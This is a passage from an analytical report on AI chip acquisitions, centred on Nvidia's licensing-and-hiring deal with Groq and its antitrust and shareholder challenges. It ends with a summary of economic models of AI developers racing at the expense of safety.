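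| Deal | Date | Price | Stated reason | Time to first product | Likely in-house date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys Mellanox | March 2019, closed April 2020 | $7 billion | Faster data centre networks | Already on sale | Late 2021 |
| Intel buys Nervana | August 2016 | $350 to 400 million | Better chips for AI | 39 months | Early 2019 |
| Intel buys Habana | December 2019 | About $2 billion | A stronger range of AI chips | Inference chip already on sale; 22 months for training chip in Amazon's cloud | November 2019 (actual launch of Nervana's chip) |
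| Meta buys Rivos | September 2025 | Undisclosed | Faster work on Meta's own chips | None known | Early 2028 |
| AMD buys Taalas | August 2026 | Undisclosed | More choice of inference chips | None yet | Early 2029 |
| Unconventional AI buys NeuReality | October 2026 | Undisclosed | Engineers with production experience | None yet | End of 2030 (original plan) |
| Intel invests in SambaNova | February 2026 | Part of a $350 million round | Joint inference systems | Chip announced with the deal | 2027 |
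| OpenAI hires capacity from Cerebras | January 2026 | More than $10 billion | Faster answers | 4 weeks | End of 2026 (Jalapeño plan) |
| OpenAI works with Broadcom | Announced October 2025 | Undisclosed | A chip designed for its own models | About 14 months, if on schedule | Early 2028 |

### When a contract is enough

A supply contract is as fast as buying the supplier when the product already exists and the supplier can make enough of it. OpenAI wanted fast answers for its users and did not need to own the chip that produced them. It can also leave when the contract ends if Jalapeño or another chip turns out better. A company that buys its supplier takes on the whole risk that the technology will become outdated.

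Ownership becomes more useful when the buyer needs to change the product. Two companies can agree on how to connect their current chips, but designing the next generation together means sharing plans years in advance, even though the supplier may also work with the buyer's competitors. A contract is also risky if the supplier is short of money or another company might buy it. A small supplier may be unable to produce as much as a large customer wants, although the customer can help by paying in advance.

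Nvidia could have tried buying chips from Groq instead of acquiring the technology. In the break-even calculation, Nvidia sells $11.3 billion of LPUs a year for two years, and they cost about $2.8 billion a year to make. If Groq had made the chips and sold them to Nvidia for twice what they cost, Nvidia would have paid an extra $2.8 billion a year, or $5.7 billion over the two years, instead of $17 billion at the start. At that volume, owning the technology would become cheaper only after six years. If sales were three times as high, it would take two years.

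The LP30 would have arrived about as soon under such a contract, since its design was nearly finished. So even if buying Groq was much faster than building an LPU, speed alone doesn't explain why Nvidia paid for the team and a licence instead of ordering chips. Nvidia may have expected very high sales, or thought that the LP40, which has to work closely with its future GPUs, needed a single team. It may have doubted that Groq could pay for production on this scale, or wanted to keep Groq's engineers from working for a rival.

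### Software, staff and factory space

Software was the most common cause of delay after these purchases. A chip is of little use until programmers can easily run their models on it, and Intel had still not achieved that with Gaudi nearly five years after buying Habana. Nvidia had an easier task with Mellanox, whose equipment already worked with Nvidia's GPUs. Groq is somewhere in between, because the deal included its compiler, but Nvidia had to make it work with software that divides the processing of each token between two very different chips.

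The buyer also has to keep the people it paid for. Nvidia turned Mellanox, which had 2,500 employees in Israel when the deal closed, into its networking division. Habana's three founders eventually started a new company, Element Labs. Calcalist reports that Element Labs will move into offices Intel is vacating, and that Intel is sending the few hundred remaining Habana employees to other sites. In the Groq deal, Nvidia reduced the risk of departures by setting aside stock that employees earn only if they stay. But stock can't keep engineers interested after managers cancel their product, as happened to Nervana's team.

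Manufacturing can also delay an acquired chip, because the buyer still needs factory capacity to make it. Nvidia avoided this problem with Groq because Samsung was already making the LPUs. Taalas made its first chip with an older TSMC process, and its chips need no HBM, so AMD may not have to give up many of its own GPUs to produce them. Owning factories doesn't necessarily help. Intel has many, but TSMC made the Gaudi chips, and moving production to Intel's factories would have required a new layout.

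### How far the cases can be trusted

These are well-known deals, not a random sample. Peddie counted 25 acquisitions among the 133 AI processor companies he was following in spring 2026, and most attracted little attention. Very successful and very unsuccessful purchases get more coverage than those that only saved a few months. Kennedy's list of Intel's acquisitions is not a random sample either, because he uses it to argue that the teams Intel bought are not the ones now winning.

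Nvidia made the successful purchase and Intel made both failed ones, so the difference in outcomes may mainly reflect that Nvidia was better run. Intel has also struggled with AI chips it designed itself, and there is little reason to think it would have overtaken Nvidia by building everything in-house. It is too early to judge the results of the four recent purchases and partnerships.

There are too few cases for a firm conclusion, but buying saved time when the product was almost finished and the buyer kept working on it. Groq's LP30 fits that description well, so Nvidia very probably got its first LPU sooner than it could have built one. It is less certain that Nvidia gained the 24 months assumed earlier. If it had started its own LPU in December 2025 and matched OpenAI's pace, it would have begun deployment in mid-2028, 22 months after the LPX entered full production. Nvidia's engineers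 are more experienced than OpenAI's were, so the gain may have been 12 to 18 months, unless Groq's compiler was as hard to copy as Ferragu believes.

### How the Groq deal affected other start-ups

Companies that missed out on Groq soon faced higher prices for the alternatives. *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (Goldman, January 2026) reported that analysts, founders and investors expected the deal to raise the valuations of other inference companies. The analyst Karl Freund thought Cerebras was an attractive target and that a buyer should act before it went public rather than after, "when it's more expensive".

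Valuations of AI chip startups rose quickly. Private investors valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion in September 2025 and $23 billion in February 2026. Etched, whose chips run only transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, was worth about $5 billion in January. By August it was worth $10.3 billion and had the memory maker SK Hynix as an investor (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). Positron's valuation reached $5 billion in September, five times its February value (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*). Positron had not yet sent the final design of its new chip for manufacturing, and it based its claims of outperforming Nvidia's systems on simulations.

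It is hard to say how much of this was due to Groq. Cerebras had signed its contract with OpenAI in January, which would have raised its value anyway. Positron uses ordinary memory from the smartphone industry, and the shortage of HBM made that more attractive during the year. Investors were already generous before the Groq deal. They valued Unconventional AI at $4.5 billion in December 2025, when it expected to need five years to make a product. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told Goldman it was hard to tell companies with something significant from those rising with the market.

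SambaNova is a partial exception, since its reported price in the talks with Intel was about a third of its 2021 valuation of $5 billion. The talks ended within weeks of the Groq announcement. SambaNova may have decided it could do better alone, or Intel may have lost interest.

Higher valuations weaken the next buyer's case for acquiring a company to save time. At the sales assumed earlier, a two-year lead in LPUs would bring AMD about $1.3 billion of gross profit. In February AMD could perhaps have bought Positron for not much more than that. By September Positron's valuation was almost four times as high, and a buyer normally has to offer more than the latest valuation to persuade the owners to sell. Companies that expect prices to rise also have a reason to buy early, before they know whether the technology works.

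## Whether the price bought time or removed a rival

A purchase that saves the buyer time can also remove a competitor. Nvidia could probably have had Groq's nearly finished chip just as soon by ordering it, but it also paid for the engineers. It may have wanted them to design chips for Nvidia, or to keep them from designing chips for a rival. If most of the $17 billion went toward keeping them from rivals, the Groq deal is a poor example of paying for time.

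### Why a dominant company can outbid a newcomer

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist may pay more for a new technology than a newcomer would, even if both could use it equally well. The newcomer bids for the profit it would earn in competition with the monopolist. The monopolist bids for the difference between its profit as the only seller and its profit with a competitor. Competition usually lowers prices, so two competing companies together earn less than one company that controls both products. The monopolist outbids the newcomer if:

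**monopolist's profit with the technology − monopolist's profit if a rival has it > rival's profit**

Some invented figures for LPUs show how this works. The profits cover all of Nvidia's AI chips over several years.

| Who sells LPUs | Nvidia's profit | Rival's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $100 billion | 0 | $100 billion |
| Nobody | $90 billion | 0 | $90 billion |
| A rival | $75 billion | $12 billion | $87 billion |

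The rival would pay up to $12 billion for the technology. Nvidia would pay up to $25 billion, with $10 billion for the profit LPUs would add and $15 billion to avoid the loss a rival would cause. The $13 billion difference equals the amount by which competition would reduce the companies' combined profit.

With these figures, Nvidia would win the bidding even if it never made an LPU, since $15 billion is more than $12 billion. This is the extreme case, in which the monopolist neither uses nor licenses the patent. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) give Gilbert and Newbery's condition for it, which is that the patent must cost less than the profit gained by keeping competitors out.

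Denial value also depends on how likely a rival would have been to get the technology without the purchase. If Nvidia put that chance at only one in three, the denial value would fall from $15 billion to $5 billion, and Nvidia's highest bid would fall to $15 billion.

The real Nvidia had a lot of profit to protect. At its revenue at the time of the deal, a competitor that forced it to cut prices by an average of 3.1% for two years would have cost it $17 billion, even if that competitor won no customers. Groq was far too small to force such cuts alone, but it might have done so if AMD or Google had owned it, or if OpenAI had become a large customer.

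### Where the argument breaks down

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most gets the technology for certain. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in such a race, even a tiny advantage lets the leader shut out its rival. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that the result reverses in a model where invention is uncertain. The dominant company invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time because, as Arrow argued, part of the new profit would only replace its existing profit.

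This objection is stronger for research projects than for Groq. The LPU already worked by December 2025, and the remaining uncertainty was how many customers would pay for it.

*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) points out another hidden assumption, that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If companies can trade patents, the more efficient developer always wins the race and one company then buys out the other. This is fairly close to what happened with Groq, a start-up that developed a chip the dominant company had not and then sold that company the technology. Salant's version changes who does the inventing, but it still ends with a single producer, so customers get no more competition.

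The argument also requires the two products to compete, but LPUs work best alongside GPUs. Jonathan Ross had wanted to buy about 100,000 GPUs from Nvidia. If an independent Groq had placed orders like that, it would have added to Nvidia's profit, and Nvidia would have gained nothing by keeping it out of the market. If Groq had instead paired its LPUs with AMD's or Google's accelerators, the combination would have competed with Nvidia's whole system. The value of keeping Groq out of the market therefore depends heavily on which company Groq would have worked with. Ross approached Nvidia first, or at least early, which suggests that Groq was not close to an alliance with another chipmaker.

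Buying one competitor helps less when others remain, and Cerebras was still independent. A generous price can also attract competitors. The economist Eric Rasmusen showed in 1988 that companies may enter a market just to be bought out by the dominant company. Investors valued Etched and Positron much more highly in the months after the deal, so Nvidia may have encouraged about as much competition as it removed.

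### Purchases that end a rival's product

Some buyers never bring what they bought to market. The drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tried to measure how often companies buy a rival's project to shut it down. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, including projects that changed owners. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of illness in the same way. Overlapping buyers were 23.4% less likely than other buyers to continue developing a project, although the two groups of projects had developed similarly before the purchase. The difference appeared mainly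 where there were few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent had a long time left to run, which are the cases where a buyer has the most profit to protect.

The researchers also checked more innocent explanations. The result held for companies with a single drug, where the buyer could not have been keeping only the best of several projects. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there, which suggests that buyers did not mainly want the scientists. Overlapping purchases, unlike other purchases, also clustered just below the value at which companies have to notify regulators. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, in which the buyer aimed to end the project.

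In *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, the consulting firm Economists Incorporated calls this evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive. Two drugs that work differently can still compete for the same patients, so the study's definition of overlap may miss some rivals and count some drugs that aren't rivals. An experienced buyer may also recognise a hopeless project sooner. Only about a fifth of acquired projects showed any further development, regardless of who bought them, so it is hard to know how many of the abandoned drugs would have reached patients.

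Technology companies are harder to study in this way. Bottan and Gautier (2025) found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft discontinued most of the AI products they acquired, but they read this as a sign that the buyers wanted the technology and staff. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) examined 1,200 purchases by large technology firms. The start-ups with patents tended to work in fields where the buyer was already active. Innovation in a field usually rose before a purchase and stayed high only if more purchases followed, so the buyers seem to have followed trends rather than started or stopped them. Ederer also co-wrote the earlier study that found a stronger result outside technology, so the weaker result here is unlikely to come from a researcher determined to find nothing.

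### A product can survive while competition ends

The Groq deal has few of the marks of a killer acquisition, in which a company buys a rival to get rid of its technology. Nvidia had the LP30 in full production within eight months, built racks for the technology, and planned two successors. About 150 to 200 of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia, according to the South Korean report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (권, 2026). More customers will probably use LPUs under Nvidia than would have under Groq.

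But a buyer can develop a product and still profit from the loss of a competitor. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "acquire to continue" in their model. The buyer sells both products and sets their prices together, so neither undercuts the other. An independent Groq would have gained from every customer who bought LPUs instead of GPUs. Nvidia gains little or nothing from such a switch, so it has a reason to price LPUs high enough to prevent it. Huang's advice that many customers should buy only GPUs fits that incentive, though it also makes sense on technical grounds.

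Developments at Groq since the deal support this less favourable view. Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks. Groq used to sell a rival chip, and it will now be running Nvidia systems built on Groq's own technology. Customers can get a better LPU than before, but they have to get the newest one from Nvidia.

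### The senators' case

In March 2026 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, asked Huang to explain the deal. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they argue that Nvidia acquired Groq "in all but name" and will use it to entrench its position. They write that Nvidia has about 90% of the market for high-end data centre GPUs, but that the market for inference chips is more competitive, partly because of Groq. Groq can still license its technology to others, but the senators expect few to want it now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia.

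They also point to a pattern. In September 2025 Nvidia had made a similar deal, for more than $900 million, with Enfabrica, a start-up whose technology connects large numbers of AI chips.

The 90% figure makes Nvidia look more dominant than it is, because it counts only GPUs. With Google's and Amazon's chips included, Nvidia's share is closer to two-thirds. The point about the engineers is stronger, because a licensed chip design soon goes out of date and another company would have to build its own team to keep up.

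OpenAI is the senators' best example. They write, citing a February Reuters story, that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some kinds of inference, and that the talks were "shut down" after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. That would cost $150 to 180 billion to build at Huang's estimate of $50 to 60 billion per gigawatt. If half of this went to Nvidia, the company would make $56 to 68 billion of gross profit at its usual margin. The Groq deal would then justify its price if it had won Nvidia between a quarter and a third of the order.

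There is no evidence that it did. Groq had never supplied anything on that scale, and within three weeks OpenAI signed with Cerebras, another source of fast chips. OpenAI may have lost some bargaining power with Nvidia because it had one fewer alternative. That would be a loss for OpenAI and a gain for Nvidia, but outsiders can't tell whether it happened without knowing the prices.

The senators asked for answers by 3 April, including whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia seems not to have published a reply. In September, an Nvidia spokesperson publicly defended the deal, calling Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and saying the system rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. This defends the deal's outcome but does not answer the senators' question about its structure.

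### How merger review works

In the United States, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing most large acquisitions. The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025. Review then has up to three stages:

1. The companies file a notification describing the deal and themselves, with some internal documents.
2. They wait, usually for 30 days, while one of the two agencies decides whether to look further. Most deals go ahead at this point.
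3. If the agency has concerns, it sends a second request, a demand for many more documents and data. The companies usually need months to comply, and the agency then has another 30 days to decide whether to sue.

A US merger investigation with a second request often takes about a year. Until it ends, the buyer can't take control of the other company or merge the two teams. Regulators in Europe, Britain and China may run their own reviews at the same time.

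The duty to notify applies when one company buys another's shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology or license it elsewhere. Non-exclusive licences and hiring generally don't count. How antitrust law applies mostly depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Groq's shareholders received large payments, although none of their shares changed hands (Axios, 2025, *Scoop*).

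The deal's structure alone therefore saved time. Nvidia made its first payment to Groq within about a month of announcing the deal. Even small purchases had taken Nvidia much longer. In April 2024 it agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli maker of GPU-sharing software, for about $700 million, and regulators took eight months to clear the deal. If a purchase of Groq had taken as long to review, Nvidia would have received approval on about the day it announced full production of the LPX.

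If buying Groq put Nvidia 12 to 18 months ahead of an in-house project, a year-long review would have used up most or all of that gain. So the argument that the purchase saved time depends as much on the deal's legal form as on the chip. Nvidia could have reduced the effect of the delay by ordering LPUs from Groq, but the two teams could not have designed the LP40 together during the review.

### What the Arm review cost Nvidia

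Nvidia had good reason to fear a long review. In September 2020 it agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese company SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to hundreds of companies, including many of Nvidia's competitors. Regulators worried that Nvidia could raise those companies' costs or hold back new designs. Britain and the European Union opened in-depth investigations, and in December 2021 the FTC sued to block the deal. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, 17 months after the announcement, and SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit.

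Groq supplied few of Nvidia's competitors, so a review of the deal would probably have been easier than the review of Nvidia's bid for Arm. But regulators could have raised a more direct objection, that Nvidia was buying a company that sold a competing chip. Even a one-in-four chance of losing the deal after a year or more would have been a serious problem for a buyer in a hurry, and for Groq, whose engineers and customers might have left during the wait.

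Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology and has since used Arm's designs in its own data centre processors. The licence let it make the products it wanted without buying Arm, and with Groq it chose a licence from the start.

### The rule against avoiding review

Under a federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, US regulators disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the notification rules. They then decide whether the companies had to notify based on the substance of the deal.

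An enforcer has to show both that the deal was in substance an acquisition and that the companies chose its form to avoid notifying regulators. The first part looks easier to prove. Nvidia took the technology, the founder and most of the team, and its accountants recorded the deal as the purchase of a business. Accounting rules don't settle the legal question, but Nvidia would find it awkward to deny to regulators that it had bought a business after reporting the purchase to investors.

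Purpose is harder to prove, because Nvidia could have other reasons to prefer a licence, such as leaving out the cloud service it didn't want. Saving time is the best business case for the deal, but that argument doesn't help Nvidia here. If its executives wrote that a licence was better because it would close in weeks instead of a year, they came close to describing the purpose that the rule forbids. In a note published on the day of the announcement and reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon called antitrust the main risk and wrote that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

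The Justice Department opened an inquiry shortly after the deal, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The *New York Times* revealed the inquiry on 9 September 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could fine the company, but it is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The inquiry was still under way in October, and the department doesn't seem to have announced any result since.

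The fine for failing to notify is so small that it gives a company in a hurry almost no reason to wait for review. The maximum is a little over $53,000 a day, or about $19 million a year. To recover $17 billion over 24 months, Nvidia needs to make about $23 million of extra gross profit a day, which is more than a full year of fines.

The department can also challenge a deal for harming competition, whether or not the companies had to notify it. Such cases are hard to win before a deal closes because, as *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026) argues, regulators have to show that harm is likely, but the evidence may appear only afterward. With Groq, the delay may help regulators a little, since they can already see which customers lost an alternative and what Groq has become. But a competitor is much harder to recreate after its engineers have spent a year working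 for someone else.

### The engineers' suit

On 2 October 2026, two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. They had left Groq before the deal but still own shares. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* names Groq's directors and a former officer as the defendants. 권 reports that Nvidia is also a defendant.

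The plaintiffs complain that Groq's board didn't hold a shareholder vote or properly try to get the best price. According to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese report on the suit, all the shareholders shared the $17 billion, but only the employees who moved received the $3 billion in Nvidia stock. The plaintiffs say that executives therefore benefited while other shareholders received a price that excluded the technology's future growth and the gains from combining it with Nvidia's. They also object to the tax on the licence fee. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought considerable value to investors and employees. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

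Delaware law requires a shareholder vote when a company sells substantially all its assets. Much of this case may therefore depend on whether a licence and a round of hiring amounted to a sale, which is also the question in the Justice Department's inquiry.

The engineers and the senators both object to the deal, but their objections imply different things about the price. If Nvidia paid a great deal to remove a rival, Groq's shareholders should have received part of that denial value on top of what the technology was worth. The engineers say they didn't even receive full value for the technology. Both complaints can be right, because without a competing bidder, Nvidia could have gained a lot from removing Groq and paid little or nothing extra for that benefit.

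### How to tell time from denial

Nvidia's likely sales give a rough idea of how much of the price the time saved can explain. If one data centre in ten followed Huang's advice, LPUs would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about $8.1 billion of it gross profit. Having them 12 to 18 months sooner would then be worth $8 to 12 billion. That gain and the $2.5 billion in development costs that Nvidia avoided would leave $2 to 6 billion of the price unexplained. If half of those LPU sales replaced GPU sales, the unexplained part would grow to $8 to 10 billion.

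A lasting lead, better chips from the new team, or denial value could fill that gap. A competitor would have cost Nvidia $10 billion just by pushing its average price down by less than 2% for two years. The calculation suggests that time alone justifies the price only if LPUs sell very well and mostly to customers who would not have bought more GPUs. It can't show that Nvidia paid for denial, because the sales figure is only an assumption.

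Better evidence may exist, though little of it is public:

| Evidence | Signs that Nvidia paid for time | Signs that it paid for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's internal documents from late 2025 | Forecasts of launch dates and early LPU sales | Forecasts of the customers or prices Nvidia would lose to Groq |
| Groq's other options | No serious bidder and no large contract close to signing | An offer from a rival chipmaker, or a large order from OpenAI |
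| Full terms of the licence | Groq can freely license its designs and hire engineers | Limits on whom Groq can supply or what it can develop |
| Price of the LPX | Low enough to replace some GPUs | High enough to protect GPU sales |
| Work of the former Groq team | The LP40 arrives on schedule | Nvidia moves the engineers to unrelated projects |

Nvidia's haste in December is consistent with both buying time and removing a rival, because a company would hurry just as much to catch a new market as it would if it had heard that OpenAI was talking to Groq. The end of those talks is the best public sign of denial value, and the quick start of production is the best sign that Nvidia wanted the product. Economists Incorporated recommends looking at the buyer's own documents, whether customers treat the products as substitutes, and whether other companies are developing similar ones. Cerebras and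 several start-ups are, which limits how much Nvidia could gain by removing Groq alone. Nvidia's documents would be the most useful evidence, and the Justice Department or the engineers' lawyers may eventually make some of them public.

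## What models and experiments show about racing and safety

An AI developer that is short of time can buy a start-up, as a chip company can, but it can also cut back on testing. If its model then causes serious harm, its competitors and the public may suffer too. Economists have studied this problem in formal models, and researchers have recently run experiments in which people and language models face a simple version of it.

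### What makes a race

In a race, there is a prize for arriving first, competitors can arrive sooner by spending more or accepting more risk, and each responds to what the others do. In a patent race, for example, the second inventor usually gets nothing. Ordinary competition has no prize for being first. A bakery that improves its bread gains customers even if a competing bakery improved its own a year ago.

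An arms race, in the usual sense, has rivals who respond to each other but no finish line. Two countries can add missiles for decades without either being able to win and stop. AI development has features of both an arms race and a race with a finish line. In many models of AI competition, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But developers also earn money month by month, and so far none has kept a lead for long. The evidence on early leads therefore doesn't yet support the assumption that there is one big prize at the end.

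### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each have a business worth $20 billion and compete for a prize of $100 billion. Each can be careful or hurry. At equal speed they have equal chances, and a company that hurries alone wins 80% of the time. Each company that hurries adds a 20% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize and both businesses. A company's expected value, in billions of dollars, is:

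**chance of no disaster × (chance of winning × 100 + 20)**

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets 32, B gets 80 |
| A hurries | A gets 80, B gets 32 | A gets 44.8, B gets 44.8 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A gains $10 billion by hurrying if B is careful, and $12.8 billion if B hurries too. B's position is the same, so both hurry. Each ends up with $44.8 billion instead of the $70 billion it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 36%.

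If the prize is below $20 billion, each company does best to be careful, whatever the other does. If it is above about $29 billion, each does best to hurry. In between, each does best to copy the other.

Raising the risk has a similar effect. If each hurrying company adds a 35% risk, hurrying alone is worth $65 billion, less than the $70 billion from both being careful. But if B hurries anyway, A still gets more by hurrying ($29.6 billion) than by being careful ($26 billion). The companies now have a problem of trust, since each would be careful if it were sure the other would be too. If the risk is above about 43%, neither hurries. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the usual label for the AI race and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the risk. In this example, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk is below 30%.

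In this example, a disaster that hits everyone makes companies no more careful than one that ruins only the company responsible. A faces the risk from B's hurrying whatever A does, so that risk lowers A's payoff without giving A a reason to slow down. If each disaster ruined only the company that caused it, both would still hurry, but each would get a higher payoff of $56 billion.

The size of the gap between the companies also matters. Suppose A is ahead and has an 80% chance of winning when both move at the same speed. Hurrying alone would raise A's chance to 95%, or B's from 20% to 50%. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too, which is worth $100 billion to it, compared with $92 billion for hurrying. But B does better by hurrying ($56 billion, compared with $40 billion for being careful), and once B hurries, A does better by hurrying too ($64 billion, compared with $56 billion).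 The company that is behind therefore starts the race. If B is so far behind that hurrying would raise its chance only from 2% to 5%, the risk isn't worth it, and both can be careful.

Real companies have more than two speeds, and they can hurry one product while testing another thoroughly. They also have reputations to protect. Both companies in the original example would be careful if hurrying cost each of them more than $12.8 billion in lost customers or expected damages. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models liability in the race between the United States and China. Uncertainty is normally a good reason to delay a large investment, but the fear that a rival will move first can remove that reason. Tan derives a level of private liability above which waiting is worthwhile again. But nobody can collect damages after a disaster that destroys the company and its insurers, so the company would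 have to pay earlier, for instance through insurance premiums or penalties for smaller accidents.

### From patent races to a shared disaster

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury published a model in which each company makes one investment in research, a larger investment makes an early breakthrough more likely, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Adding a competitor makes each company invest less, because its chance of winning falls, but the invention still arrives sooner on average. A year later Tom Lee and Louis Wilde let companies pay for research as they went instead of all at the start, and found that each company invests more when it has more rivals. So in these models, whether competition makes a company invest more depends on how it pays for its research.

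Companies in Loury's model never find out how their rivals are doing. In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 model, they can see their rivals' progress and respond to it. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them shrinks.

The worst outcome of these patent races is wasted money. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added the risk of disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety lowers its score in the race. The competitor with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a competitor minds losing to a rival. A competitor with an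 enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

For two competitors who know each other's strength, the solution is simple:

**winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity**, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, complete safety would set a team back by 1, and enmity is 1. The leader can give up 0.2 of progress for safety and still win. If it gave up more, the follower would drop its own precautions and overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%. With enmity of 0.5, the follower minds losing less and won't cut its precautions as far, so the leader can give up 0.4 for safety and the risk falls to 60%.

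Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra competitors can increase the danger. Information about everyone's capabilities can too, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety. Their assumption that safety always slows a competitor down is too simple. A company that sells coding agents to businesses needs them to be reliable, and some of the work that makes them reliable also makes them safer.

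### When companies can watch each other

The competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Their model also has no finish line, and each company continuously earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge, which neither company controls, improves at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only while at least one company's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle.

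Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both companies always go at full speed, with pacing, where they advance only as fast as safety knowledge. Which of these can last depends on two cutoffs for the yearly risk of disaster while racing:

- below **(1 − g) × (α − β)**, only racing can last
- above **(1 − g) × α**, pacing can last but racing can't
- between the two, either can last

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the growth in a company's profit from its own full-speed progress, and β is the profit it loses to its rival's. Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's profit by 10% and cuts its rival's by 6%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 2% and 5% a year. If progress affected profits ten times as much, they would be 20% and 50%. Companies in a very profitable, fast-growing market may therefore race despite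 risks that would deter them in other markets.

Below the lower cutoff, either company would do better to leave a pacing arrangement and race forever, whatever its rival did. Above the upper cutoff, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, both companies would prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone, though the threat of a permanent race can keep both of them pacing.

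That threat works only if a company can tell that its rival has sped up. If developers keep new models private for a time, one that cheats gains a lead before anyone notices. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 8% a year, pacing can withstand a detection delay of more than six years if the risk is 3% a year, but less than seven months if the risk is 2.1%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the risk is barely high enough to justify pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay.

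*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that cannot resume development once they stop. Only developing new technology is dangerous, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite date, but later than they would without rivalry. In one example, the companies share a prize and the risk grows over time. With the values used there, the more advanced company stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units of time after the start. If the prize were split equally regardless of progress, that company would stop after 1.0 unit.

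If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes. Doubts about whether a rival is rational can have the same result. But learning faster doesn't always help, because it also makes waiting for the other company to stop first less risky. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in transparency can keep both companies from stopping at once when they otherwise would have, while a larger improvement leads them to do so again.

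These findings are compatible with the earlier one that information increases danger, because they concern a different kind of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a competitor learns how far it must cut safety to win, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a competitor learns whether a rival is keeping its side of an arrangement. Publishing benchmark scores provides more of the first kind of information, while letting inspectors see unreleased models provides more of the second.

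### More competitors and cheaper computing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

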